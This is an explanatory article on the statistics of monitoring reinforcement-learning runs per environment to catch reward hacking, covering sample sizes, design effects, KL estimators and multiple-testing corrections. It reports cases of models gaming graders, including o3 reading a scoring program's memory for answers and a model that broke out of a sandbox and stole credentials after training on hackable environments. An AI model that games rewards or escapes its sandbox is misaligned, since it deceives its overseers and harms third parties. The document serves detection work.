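# The statistical cost of splitting reinforcement learning metrics by environment

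## Training on many environments, and why the average curve can hide an exploit

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An environment is a type of task, such as sorting a list of numbers or solving Sudoku puzzles, with its own prompts and its own grader, which is either a program or a second model. The large runs of 2025 and 2026 train on many environments at once. Engineers usually follow such a run on a few curves that average over all the model's attempts in a training step.

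Splitting the metrics by environment means drawing those curves separately for each stratum, the part of the training data that comes from one environment. The purpose is to catch exploits, which are behaviours that earn reward without doing the intended task. Learning an exploit is called reward hacking. However, each separate curve is noisy because it is based on few attempts, and several hundred noisy curves produce many false alarms, which are flags on environments where nothing of interest has changed.

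### One training step

Each training step begins with a set of prompts. The model being trained, called the policy, makes several attempts at each prompt. Each attempt is a rollout, and the rollouts from the same prompt in one step form a group. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for 400 environments. For each place in the batch, a program picks an environment uniformly at random, generates a new problem from it, collects 16 rollouts from the policy and scores them with that environment's own grader. In the sorting environment, an answer that the grader cannot parse scores −1 and a list of the wrong length scores −0.5. Any other list scores $(x/N)^{10}$, where $x$ of the $N$ positions are correct. Once the batch is full, a single update changes the policy's weights, which all 400 environments share.

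The usual update rules compare a rollout only with the others in its group. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from which the RLVE algorithm descends, a rollout with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and the update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable. A group in which every rollout scores the same gives no signal, so Zeng and colleagues discard such groups and draw prompts in batches of 384 until they have 128 usable ones.

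This rule is enough for an exploit to spread. Suppose that in a group of 16 rollouts, six solve the problem, one exploits a flaw in the grader and nine fail. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, all seven passing rollouts receive the same advantage, about 1.13, so the update reinforces the exploit with the same weight as each correct solution.

In a hypothetical training run, each step uses 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 1,024 rollouts. The prompts are drawn from 400 equally likely environments, and graders mark each rollout as pass or fail. The pass rate is 0.40 in every environment until the policy learns an exploit in one of them, which raises the pass rate there to 0.70. If the exploit always passes and honest attempts still pass 40% of the time, half of the rollouts in that environment must be using the exploit, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.70.

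### What reward, KL to the reference policy and entropy measure

The reward curve shows the mean score of the rollouts in a step, which in a pass-or-fail environment is the pass rate. An exploit raises it by definition, but honest learning raises it too. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, separate the true objective, which nobody observes directly, from the proxy reward, which the grader computes. The curve plots only the proxy. Reward hacking is then a shift toward outputs that score high on the proxy and worse on the true objective.

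Training reward can also rise without either an exploit or an improvement that transfers to other tasks. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LegoEnv*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model on office tasks such as paying invoices, and tested it during training on a benchmark that shared no application with the training tasks. From step 40 onward, the benchmark score stayed between 38.3% and 41.3% while the training reward kept climbing. They attribute this to the policy fitting its training environments after it had learned whatever transfers. This is not an exploit, but it would be hard to distinguish from one on a reward curve.

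KL to the reference policy measures how far the model has moved from a fixed earlier version, often the one that the run started from. For a prompt $x$ it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right],$$

the average, over rollouts $y$ from the current policy $\pi$, of how much more probable each rollout is now than it was under the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Some training recipes subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward to hold the model near its starting point. Zeng and colleagues do without that penalty; a run like theirs can still log the metric, at the cost of passing the rollouts through the reference model as well.

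An exploit that the reference policy almost never produced will push this metric up, but perhaps not by much. Suppose, in the invented run, that the reference policy used the exploit in one rollout out of 100 and the current policy uses it in one out of two. If nothing else about the rollouts changes, KL to the reference policy in that environment rises by

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.61$$

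nats per rollout (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). Spread over a rollout of 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time, that is 0.0003 nats per token. A shortcut which the model already half knew leaves a faint trace here even when it has taken over half of an environment.

Entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token: $-\sum p \log p$ over the possible tokens, averaged over the positions in the rollouts. It is close to zero when one continuation is nearly certain, so an exploit that repeats the same short template should eventually lower it. Entropy may rise first, though, because a policy that chooses the exploit half the time has ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of uncertainty about that choice, compared with 0.06 when it chose the exploit once in 100 rollouts. An exploit therefore doesn't reliably move entropy in one direction.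 These are deductions from the definitions, and a real exploit may also move both metrics by changing the length and style of the rollouts.

### How many environments real runs mix

Developers mix environments because the resulting model generalises better. Zeng and colleagues trained the same models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments and tested them on 50 held-out environments. Accuracy rose with each larger collection, and their main runs used all 400 environments. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on a 120-billion-parameter model, states that training on a single environment caused severe regressions on other benchmarks, while training on all the environments together gave stable gains.

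| Run | Environments in the mix | Prompts per step | Rollouts per prompt | Rollouts per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVE (Zeng and colleagues) | 400 | 128 | 16 | 2,048 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | 21 | 256 | 16 | 4,096 |
| LegoEnv (Jiang and colleagues) | 1,516 single tasks | 12 | 8 | 96 |
| Invented example | 400 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |

The counts in the second column use different definitions of an environment. Jiang and colleagues count each concrete task as one, so paying a month's approved invoices and escalating the overdue invoices in the same applications are two environments. Under the definition used here, many of their 1,516 environments would be prompts within a single environment. By contrast, the training data for NVIDIA's 21 environments include Reasoning Gym, which is itself a suite of varied reasoning tasks. The definition matters for monitoring because an exploit in a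 small part of a broad environment can be hidden by that environment's average, just as an exploit in a narrow environment can be hidden by the average of the whole run.

More environments also mean more graders, and checking graders in advance does not find every fault. Jiang and colleagues admitted an environment only if its grader rejected the untouched starting state and accepted a reference solution. In one round, a capable model still had no accepted attempt in eight tries on 1,324 of the 4,662 environments. In about half of those cases, the grader checked for something that was in neither the request nor the business rule. These graders were too strict rather than exploitable, so the figure does not directly measure how common exploits are, but it does show how easily a faulty grader can pass a careful test. Their 997 repairs also came down to 33 root causes, which suggests that where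 environments share grader code or building instructions, the same exploitable flaw may appear in several of them.

### Hacking rates by task

The average curve loses more information when models hack some tasks more often than others, and the evidence suggests that they do. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents three families of machine-learning tasks on synthetic tables, each with a planted shortcut that inflates the score on a public test set but fails on a hidden one.

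In the first family, records from the same source, such as a user or a device, appear in both the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. Agents hacked 82.5% of those runs. In the second family, the public test contains near-copies of training records, and agents hacked 72.5% of runs. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so an agent can beat 50% only by luck or by fitting the particular public labels. Agents hacked 16.3% of those runs.

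The last number is the least certain. The two models that judged the runs put it at 11.7% and 21.0%, and they were instructed to excuse an agent that read the test labels as long as its final solution did not incorporate them. Even the higher estimate is about 60 points below the first family's rate. The average over all the runs is 57.1%, which does not describe any of the three families.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, reports an older and more extreme case involving o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs across HCAST, its broad suite of software tasks. On one task in RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems, o3 eventually hacked in every run. In one published example, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor, but its code searched the scoring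 program's memory for the correct answer and returned that. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, perhaps because the model could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, though RE-Bench tasks may also be harder and their scaffolding differed. The figures are for an early version of o3, and METR's detection methods missed some cases.

Both sets of numbers come from evaluations, not training curves. As METR points out, a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation, and its behavior there is evidence of what it learned earlier. In training, each rewarded exploit makes the next one more likely, so the rate within an environment can climb from near zero to near one. Neither study measured how fast this happens. Both do support the invented run's assumption that the chance of an exploit depends heavily on the task, and that a large mix may contain a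 badly affected environment among many clean ones.

### Why one exploited environment matters

When a model exploits an environment, it at least stops learning the intended task there. The larger worry is that the hacking will spread to other tasks, because every environment updates the same weights. In an experiment made public in August 2026, Anthropic tested this by training a model of its large Opus class on 80 production environments that the company knew were hackable. The model learned to hack them. In simulated cybersecurity evaluations, it also broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked third-party infrastructure to get an answer key. The checkpoint that training started from never carried out such attacks.

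This is strong evidence that a great deal of reward hacking can change how a model behaves elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about a run with one bad environment in 400, where the model would do far less of it, and the experiment does not show how much hacking is needed to cause the change. The model also appeared aligned in evaluations with no clear grader or no misaligned route to a high score, and ordinary behavioural tests gave little sign of the problem. Developers therefore have good reason to look for exploits during training, because tests of the finished model could easily miss them.

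### The size of the trace in the average

On the run-wide curve the trace is tiny. An environment that supplies a share $w$ of the rollouts, and whose pass rate rises by $\delta$, lifts the average by $w\delta$. In the invented run the average goes from 0.40 to

$$\frac{399 \times 0.40 + 0.70}{400} = 0.40075,$$

a rise of 0.00075. Out of 1,024 rollouts the expected number of passes grows from 409.6 to about 410.4, less than one additional pass per step. Chance alone moves the average by about 0.015 between one step and the next, twenty times as much. Even if the exploit took over completely and every rollout in the environment passed, the average would gain only 0.0015. The other metrics dilute in the same way: the 1.61 nats by which KL to the reference policy rose in the affected environment become 0.004 nats per rollout across the run.

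Averaging over many steps would reduce the noise but would not show what caused the rise. The curve would look the same if all 400 environments had each improved by 0.00075 without any exploit, and ordinary learning can easily produce a change of that size. Raising the average by 0.03 would take 40 environments with exploits as large as this one.

The average hides the exploit mainly because there are so many environments. In a mix of 21 equally sampled environments, the same exploit would raise the average by 0.014, nineteen times as much as with 400, and a patient observer might notice. With 400, the full jump from 0.40 to 0.70 is visible only on the environment's own curve, which receives an average of two or three rollouts per step.

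## How few samples stand behind each environment's curve

In the invented run, 400 environments share the 64 prompts of a training step, so each environment gets 0.16 prompts per step on average, or 2.56 rollouts. It never gets exactly 2.56, because rollouts arrive in groups of 16. One of its prompts turns up about once in six steps, and the environment is absent from a share of

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{400}\right)^{64}\approx 0.85$$

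of all steps. A curve with one point per step would be mostly gaps, so engineers have to pool several steps. Over 50 steps an environment receives 8 prompts and 128 rollouts on average, though chance makes the split uneven. About 92% of the environments get between 4 and 13 prompts, and five or six of the 400 get two or fewer.

### The standard error of an environment's mean

Suppose that a stratum contains $n$ independent rollouts whose rewards have variance $\sigma^2$. The sum of the rewards then has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ to get the mean divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/n$. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed mean and the true one. For pass-or-fail rewards, $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate, so

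$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same formula for benchmark scores. With a pass rate of 0.40 and 128 rollouts, the standard error is 0.043. The exploit's jump from 0.40 to 0.70 would be about seven standard errors and easy to detect.

This is much too optimistic, because the 128 rollouts come from only 8 prompts. Some Sudoku puzzles are easier than others, so if one rollout solves a puzzle, the other 15 in its group probably will too. Sixteen passes on one easy puzzle are weak evidence of how the policy does on the rest of the environment.

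The size of this effect depends on how much the prompts differ. Let $p_i$ be the policy's chance of passing prompt $i$. The variance of a single rollout has two parts: $\sigma_b^2$, the variance of $p_i$ from prompt to prompt, and $\sigma_w^2$, the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is the randomness left once the prompt is fixed. The correlation between two rollouts in the same group is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

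In a group of $G$ rollouts, the variance of the sum is $G\sigma^2$ plus $\rho\sigma^2$ for each of the $G(G-1)$ ordered pairs. The variance of the group's mean is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{G}\,\bigl[1+(G-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) credits it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. Dividing the number of rollouts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent rollouts that would give an equally precise estimate.

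With $G = 16$ and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.3, the design effect is 5.5, so the 128 rollouts are equivalent to about 23 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.043 to 0.102, and the exploit's jump is three standard errors instead of seven.

Making the groups larger would hardly help. At $\rho = 0.3$, about 87% of the variance of a group's mean comes from the choice of prompt. Sixteen rollouts on one prompt carry as much information as 2.9 independent ones, 32 carry as much as 3.1, and no number can carry more than $1/\rho$, or 3.3. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports the same limit for language models that rate an item repeatedly, with ten ratings of one item carrying as much information as one or two independent ratings. Doubling the number of prompts, however, doubles the effective sample size.

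### Measured correlations

The assumed value of 0.3 is at the low end of what researchers have measured. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran models five times on each of 99 recent LeetCode programming problems. Across the 14 models whose settings they could control, the correlation had a median of 0.744 and ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five times. They also checked the design effect formula against a resampling method. Under the formula, error bars that ignore the grouping would be too narrow by a factor of 1.99, and the measured factor was 2.05.

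Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the correlation on tasks closer to those of agent training, usually with 64 attempts per question. On GAIA, whose questions require tools and several steps of work, the correlation ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest level, where the model answered only 6.6% of questions correctly, to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.71.

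The table applies these correlations to the invented environment over 50 steps.

| Correlation ρ | Where it comes from | Design effect | Effective sample size of 128 rollouts | Standard error | Exploit's jump, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent rollouts | 1.0 | 128 | 0.043 | 6.9 |
| 0.30 | Assumed; also the lowest value on GAIA | 5.5 | 23 | 0.102 | 3.0 |
| 0.50 | Lowest value on FRAMES | 8.5 | 15 | 0.126 | 2.4 |
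| 0.74 | Median on LeetCode | 12.1 | 11 | 0.151 | 2.0 |

Correlations may be lower in training than on LeetCode, because training runs usually sample at higher temperatures than the 0.3 that Zhou and colleagues used. Temperature controls how random the model's choices are. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, if pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at temperature 1, then $\sigma_b^2 = 1/12$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 1/6$, so $\rho = 1/3$. At temperature 0, each question gets the same answer every time, and the correlation is 1. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a shift in the same direction when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of understanding code. Differences between questions were the larger source of noise at temperature 0.2, and randomness in the answers was the larger source at 0.8.

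Training software may also choose prompts of suitable difficulty. Zeng and colleagues, for example, shift each environment's difficulty range as the policy's accuracy changes. Choosing prompts this way should bring the pass probabilities closer together and lower $\rho$. So 0.3 is a plausible value for training, but it is an assumption, and a developer can replace it with an estimate from the run's logs.

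Prompts can be correlated with each other too. Qiu studied GSM-Symbolic, which makes many variants of each grade-school mathematics problem from a template. A score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each came from its own template, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. This does no harm if an environment draws a template independently for every prompt, but if the data loader serves several variants of one template together, the 8 prompts in a window might give only as much information as two or three independent ones. The strength of the correlation depends on the source. For software tasks that share a code repository, the median correlation was only 0.034.

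### Error bars from eight prompts

A window with only a few prompts also makes it hard to estimate the noise. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which use the data to estimate the correlation within groups. When all groups are the same size, this amounts to treating each group's mean as a single observation. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one.

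With few groups, however, the clustered version is also unreliable. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. Both clustered and unclustered error bars were too narrow when based on the central limit theorem, the rule that averages of many observations follow a bell curve. These error bars also shrink to zero width when the answers are all right or all wrong.

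In the invented run, about one group in nine will be all passes or all fails if the prompts' pass probabilities follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. When all 16 samples in a group fail, the naive error bar shrinks to a single point at zero. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for independent data, runs from 0 to 0.19. Using the effective sample size of 2.9 instead of 16 widens it to roughly 0 to 0.57. That range includes the environment's normal pass rate of 0.40, as it should when the data come from a single prompt that happened to fail every time.

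Qiu's results suggest estimating the correlation from other data. With tasks from only two repositories, nominal 95% intervals based on resampling whole repositories contained the true score 53% of the time, and with one repository they never did. Ordinary intervals widened by the square root of the design effect, with $\rho$ taken from earlier results, contained it 94–95% of the time. A training run produces 64 groups per step, which is enough to estimate an average correlation quickly and apply it to every environment. That average may fit some environments poorly, because $\rho$ may differ between them as much as it does between the GAIA and FRAMES results.

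### KL to the reference policy

According to *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book's online course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, practitioners watch KL to the reference policy during training, and a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. A noisy estimate is good enough to catch such a value, but it's less suitable for finding an exploit that adds 1.61 nats per rollout in one environment.

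The standard estimator of the KL divergence, often called k1, is the average of $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the sampled rollouts. It is unbiased, so its errors cancel out over many samples. But Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that it is very noisy and can be negative, though the true value cannot. In the invented run, where the policy went from using the exploit in 1 in 100 rollouts to 1 in 2, each rollout with the exploit contributes 3.91 nats and each one without it −0.68. The mean is 1.61 but the standard deviation is 2.30, before counting any other difference between the two policies.

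*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) describes less noisy alternatives. One, known as k2, is half the squared log-ratio, which has low variance but some bias. The bias is small when the two policies are close, but here they are not, and k2 would average 3.94 nats, more than twice the true value. Another, k3, adds $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi - 1$ to the log-ratio of each rollout. The added term averages zero over rollouts from the current policy, so k3 stays unbiased. k3 is also never negative, and in this example it cuts the standard deviation from 2.30 to 1.32.

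The weakness of k3 is its heavy tail, which means that rare rollouts can contribute enormous values. Amini and colleagues show that its variance can be unbounded. Suppose honest attempts have fallen from 99% of rollouts under the reference policy to 0.1% under the current policy, and the rest use the exploit. The true KL divergence is 4.59 nats. Each exploiting rollout contributes 3.61, but an honest one contributes 982. A window of 128 independent rollouts has a 12% chance of including at least one honest attempt, and a single one would raise the average from 3.6 to 11.3. The curve would usually be too low and would occasionally jump, even with no change in the policy.

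Amini and colleagues propose a different remedy. At each position in a sampled rollout, their estimator computes the divergence exactly over all possible next tokens, instead of using only the sampled token. They prove that this technique, called Rao-Blackwellization, never increases the variance. If a single token decides whether the policy exploits or makes an honest attempt, the exact sum at that position is the same whichever token is sampled, so this source of noise disappears. In their experiment, on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, the new estimator was the most stable of those they compared. Monitoring with it would require the full next-token probabilities of both models, whereas k1 and k3 need only the probability of the sampled token.

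The rollouts must also come from the current policy. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the distribution being scored. If a run reuses rollouts from older weights, the curve is still non-negative, but it is no longer an unbiased estimate of KL to the reference policy.

### Entropy and averages over tokens

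Entropy has only part of this problem, because the software can compute it exactly at each position from the next-token probabilities. The remaining noise comes from which prompts and partial answers are in the sample. The correlations that Zhou, Mustahsan and their colleagues measured concern correct answers, so they do not show how much entropy varies from prompt to prompt.

For a metric logged per token, the effective number of samples depends on how the tokens are averaged. Averaging within each rollout and then across rollouts gives every rollout the same weight. Pooling all the tokens in a stratum weights each rollout by its length. If 15 rollouts have 1,000 tokens each and one has 15,000, the long one supplies half of the pooled average. If the rollouts are otherwise equally noisy, the pooled average of all 16 is only as precise as an average over $(\sum \ell)^2/\sum \ell^2 = 3.75$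 rollouts of equal length, where $\ell$ is the length of each rollout.

Pooling can also hide a short exploit. If the exploit takes 500 tokens and an honest attempt takes 5,000, an exploit in half of the rollouts accounts for only 9% of the tokens. Tokens from one rollout share a prompt and a line of reasoning, so the design effect applies to them as well, and a large token count does not make a metric precise. With a correlation of 0.01 between tokens, a rollout of 5,000 tokens carries about as much information as 98 independent tokens.

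### What smoothing costs

Pooling more steps reduces the noise, but slowly. The standard error falls with the square root of the window's length, while the lag grows in proportion to the length. For a pass rate that jumps suddenly, an average over the last $W$ steps shows half of the jump after $W/2$ steps and all of it after $W$. In the invented run, with $\rho = 0.3$, this gives:

| Window (steps) | Average number of prompts | Standard error | Steps until the curve shows half the jump |
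|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.23 | 5 |
| 50 | 8 | 0.10 | 25 |
| 200 | 32 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 800 | 128 | 0.025 | 400 |

The 10-step window would respond quickly, but it contains no data in 20% of cases. The 800-step window is precise, but by the time it shows the full jump, the policy has trained on the exploit for 800 steps. An exponential moving average, which gives each new step a weight $\alpha$ and gradually reduces the weight of older steps, has the same trade-off. When data arrives regularly, setting $\alpha = 2/(W+1)$ gives the average the same noise and mean data age as a window of $W$ steps.

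Under good conditions, smoothing can work almost as well as averaging independent measurements. Wang compared two training runs on the same 500 software tasks. With one answer per task, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors, while five independent measurements would have given at most $1.7\times\sqrt5 = 3.8$.

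His comparison used the same tasks every time, so differences in difficulty largely cancelled out. Training curves don't have this advantage, because each window contains new prompts. If an environment in the invented run had 8 fixed test prompts, with 16 rollouts each per measurement, the choice of prompts would add no noise to comparisons over time. Each measurement's standard error around the true average for those prompts would be 0.036 instead of 0.102. The developer would have to run these rollouts in addition to the training rollouts and keep the prompts out of training, since the policy could otherwise learn their answers.

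### Small environments and discarded groups

Real runs may sample some environments much more than others. In the invented run, an environment with a tenth of the equal share would receive an average of 0.8 prompts per 50 steps, and 45% of 50-step windows would contain none of its prompts. It would need 500 steps to collect the 8 prompts that an environment with an equal share collects in 50. In a run like NVIDIA's, with 21 environments and 256 prompts per step, equal sampling would give each environment about 12 prompts per step.

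A developer can instead let the window's length vary, adding a point to an environment's curve each time it collects a set number of prompts. Zeng and colleagues use a similar rule to adjust difficulty. Their software checks the policy's accuracy at an environment's hardest current level only after a minimum number of rollouts there, then resets the count. Using such a rule for monitoring makes all the curves about equally noisy, but the curves of rarely sampled environments become more out of date.

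Filtering can make sampling unequal even when the original draw was uniform. Some runs, like that of Zeng and colleagues, discard groups with identical rewards before the update. If the software computed the curves after this step, environments that were very easy or very hard for the policy would lose data. Once an exploit succeeded in every rollout, every group from that environment would have identical rewards, and its curve would have no new data. The curves should therefore use all rollouts, including those discarded before the update.

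### When the split curve beats the average

Despite all this noise, the split curve can still be much better than the run-wide average. Suppose that $K$ equally sampled environments each supply $n$ effective rollouts in a window, and that an exploit raises the pass rate by $\delta$ in $m$ of them. The signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the change divided by the standard error, is

$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}$$

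on the curve of one affected environment. On the average, the change is only $m\delta/K$, but there are $K$ times as many rollouts, so the ratio is

$$\frac{m\delta/K}{\sigma/\sqrt{Kn}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt K}\cdot\frac{\delta}{\sigma/\sqrt n}.$$

The split curve is therefore better by a factor of $\sqrt K/m$. The window length and the design effect cancel if they are the same for both curves.

In the invented run, $K = 400$ and $m = 1$, so the factor is 20. Over 50 steps, the affected environment's curve has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3.0. For the average, 51,200 rollouts are equivalent to about 9,300 independent ones, which gives a standard error of 0.0051 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.15. Both ratios assume that the normal pass rate is known. Estimating it from an earlier window of the same length would divide both by $\sqrt2$.

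Splitting loses its advantage as an exploit spreads to more environments. With 20 affected environments, one split curve and the average both have a ratio of 3.0. With 40, the average reaches 5.9 while each split curve stays at 3.0, and if the pass rate rose by 0.30 everywhere, the average would reach 59. Splitting is better only when an exploit affects fewer than $\sqrt K$ environments. This comparison somewhat favors splitting, because a developer who watches 400 curves needs a stricter threshold for each.

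It also slightly understates the noise in the average, because it assumes that every environment has the same normal pass rate. If pass rates differ, the average also moves when a step happens to contain more prompts from easy environments. When Qiu removed this kind of variation by drawing 40 software tasks in equal numbers from 8 repositories, the score was slightly less noisy than when he drew them at random from all of them. A run can get much the same benefit by averaging the environments' means with fixed weights, once the window is long enough for every environment to have data.

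Developers can also draw curves for families of environments, such as those that share grader code and may therefore share a flaw. Suppose 20 environments in the invented run share a faulty grader and the policy exploits it in all of them. The family's curve would have a signal-to-noise ratio of 13, compared with 3.0 for each environment's own curve and 3.0 for the run-wide average. If the policy exploited the grader in only one of the 20, the family's ratio would fall to 0.66, and that environment's own curve would again show the exploit most clearly.

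## How false alarms multiply, and how corrections for many tests work

On a page of several hundred curves, a few will jump by three standard errors even when nothing has changed. The number of these false alarms depends on how often chance pushes a single curve past that threshold and on the total number of checks across all curves.

### P-values and the count of tests

A p-value is the probability, if nothing has changed, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose an environment in the invented run shows a pass rate of 0.70 over 50 steps, against its normal 0.40. With a standard error of 0.102, the new rate is about 3.0 standard errors above normal (2.95 before rounding), a distance called z. Under the bell curve, an unaffected environment would reach a z at least that high with probability 0.0016, which is the p-value. This p-value is one-sided because it includes only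 rises. A two-sided p-value also includes falls of the same size, so it is twice as large.

*Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) defines a p-value as valid if, when nothing has changed, it falls at or below any threshold $c$ with probability at most $c$. A developer who flags every p-value of 0.01 or less will therefore flag at most 1% of unaffected environments in the long run. The p-value is not the probability that the environment is healthy.

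A familiar alarm rule flags any curve more than three standard errors from normal in either direction. For one healthy curve this happens with probability 0.0027, or once in 370 tests. But the invented run has 400 environments and three metrics (reward, KL to the reference policy and entropy), which makes 1,200 tests in each 50-step window. Over 1,000 steps there are 20 separate windows and

$$400 \times 3 \times 20 = 24{,}000$$

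tests. If nothing is wrong anywhere, the rule still produces about $24{,}000 \times 0.0027 \approx 65$ false alarms, a little more than three per window.

That expected number is the same whether or not the tests are independent. The chance of getting at least one false alarm does depend on it. For $m$ independent tests, each with false-alarm probability $\alpha$, it is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^m,$$

which comes to 66% for the 400 reward curves in one window and 96% for all 1,200 curves.

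People easily misjudge how many significant results chance will produce. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, retell a story from the statistician John Tukey's 1976 class notes. A young psychologist ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. A senior researcher then pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

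The count of 24,000 applies if the developer tests each window once, when it is complete. Checking the same curves after every step adds many more tests, which overlap and need different statistical methods.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$ and flags an environment only if its p-value is at most $\alpha/m$. Each unaffected environment then has a probability of at most $\alpha/m$ of being flagged, and there are at most $m$ such environments. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false alarm among all the tests, is at most $\alpha$. This bound holds whether or not the tests are independent.

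Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and can flag more results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, then $\alpha/(m-2)$ and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. It flags every result before that one.

Holm's method loosens its thresholds as it goes, yet the probability of any false alarm stays at or below $\alpha$. Suppose that $N$ of the $m$ environments are unaffected. By the Bonferroni argument, all $N$ of their p-values lie above $\alpha/N$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If Holm's method reaches one of these environments, it has so far flagged only affected ones, of which there are at most $m-N$, so the threshold is at most $\alpha/N$. In that case the p-value is above the threshold and the method stops. Holm also flags everything that Bonferroni flags, so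 Bonferroni's main advantage is convenience, since its threshold is known in advance and a dashboard can draw it as a line.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false alarms among all flags raised. It also sorts the p-values, but it looks for the largest rank $i$ at which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i\,\alpha}{m}$$

and flags the $i$ environments with the smallest p-values, including any that missed their own threshold along the way. The reasoning is as follows. If a developer flags every p-value up to some threshold $t$, the expected number of false alarms is at most $mt$. If that threshold produces $R$ flags, then $mt/R$ is a cautious estimate of the share that are false. Benjamini-Hochberg chooses the most generous $t$ for which the estimate is no more than $\alpha$.

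The three methods disagree on the following eight invented p-values, with $\alpha = 0.05$.

| Rank $i$ | p-value | Bonferroni, $\alpha/8$ | Holm, $\alpha/(9-i)$ | Benjamini-Hochberg, $i\alpha/8$ | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | All three |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.01250 | Holm, Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
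| 4 | 0.024 | 0.00625 | 0.01000 | 0.02500 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 | 0.03125 | None |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | 0.03750 | None |
| 7 | 0.470 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 | 0.04375 | None |
| 8 | 0.810 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 | None |

An uncorrected 5% rule would flag five environments, while Bonferroni flags one. Holm flags two, because the second p-value, 0.007, is below $0.05/7$, and it stops at the third, 0.020. Benjamini-Hochberg flags four. The third p-value is slightly above its own threshold, but the fourth is below its threshold of 0.025, and the method also flags every p-value smaller than one that passes.

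Benjamini-Hochberg can reject many more hypotheses than Holm on real data. When Hemerik applied both methods to 279 p-values from a dataset on property sales, Holm rejected 36 hypotheses and Benjamini-Hochberg rejected 58.

### The exploit against a corrected threshold

For the 400 reward curves of the invented run, a Bonferroni correction at 5% sets the p-value threshold at $0.05/400 = 0.000125$. A one-sided test suits reward because an exploit raises it. In that test, the threshold corresponds to a z of 3.66. Over 50 steps, an environment's observed pass rate would have to exceed $0.40 + 3.66 \times 0.102 \approx 0.77$ to be flagged.

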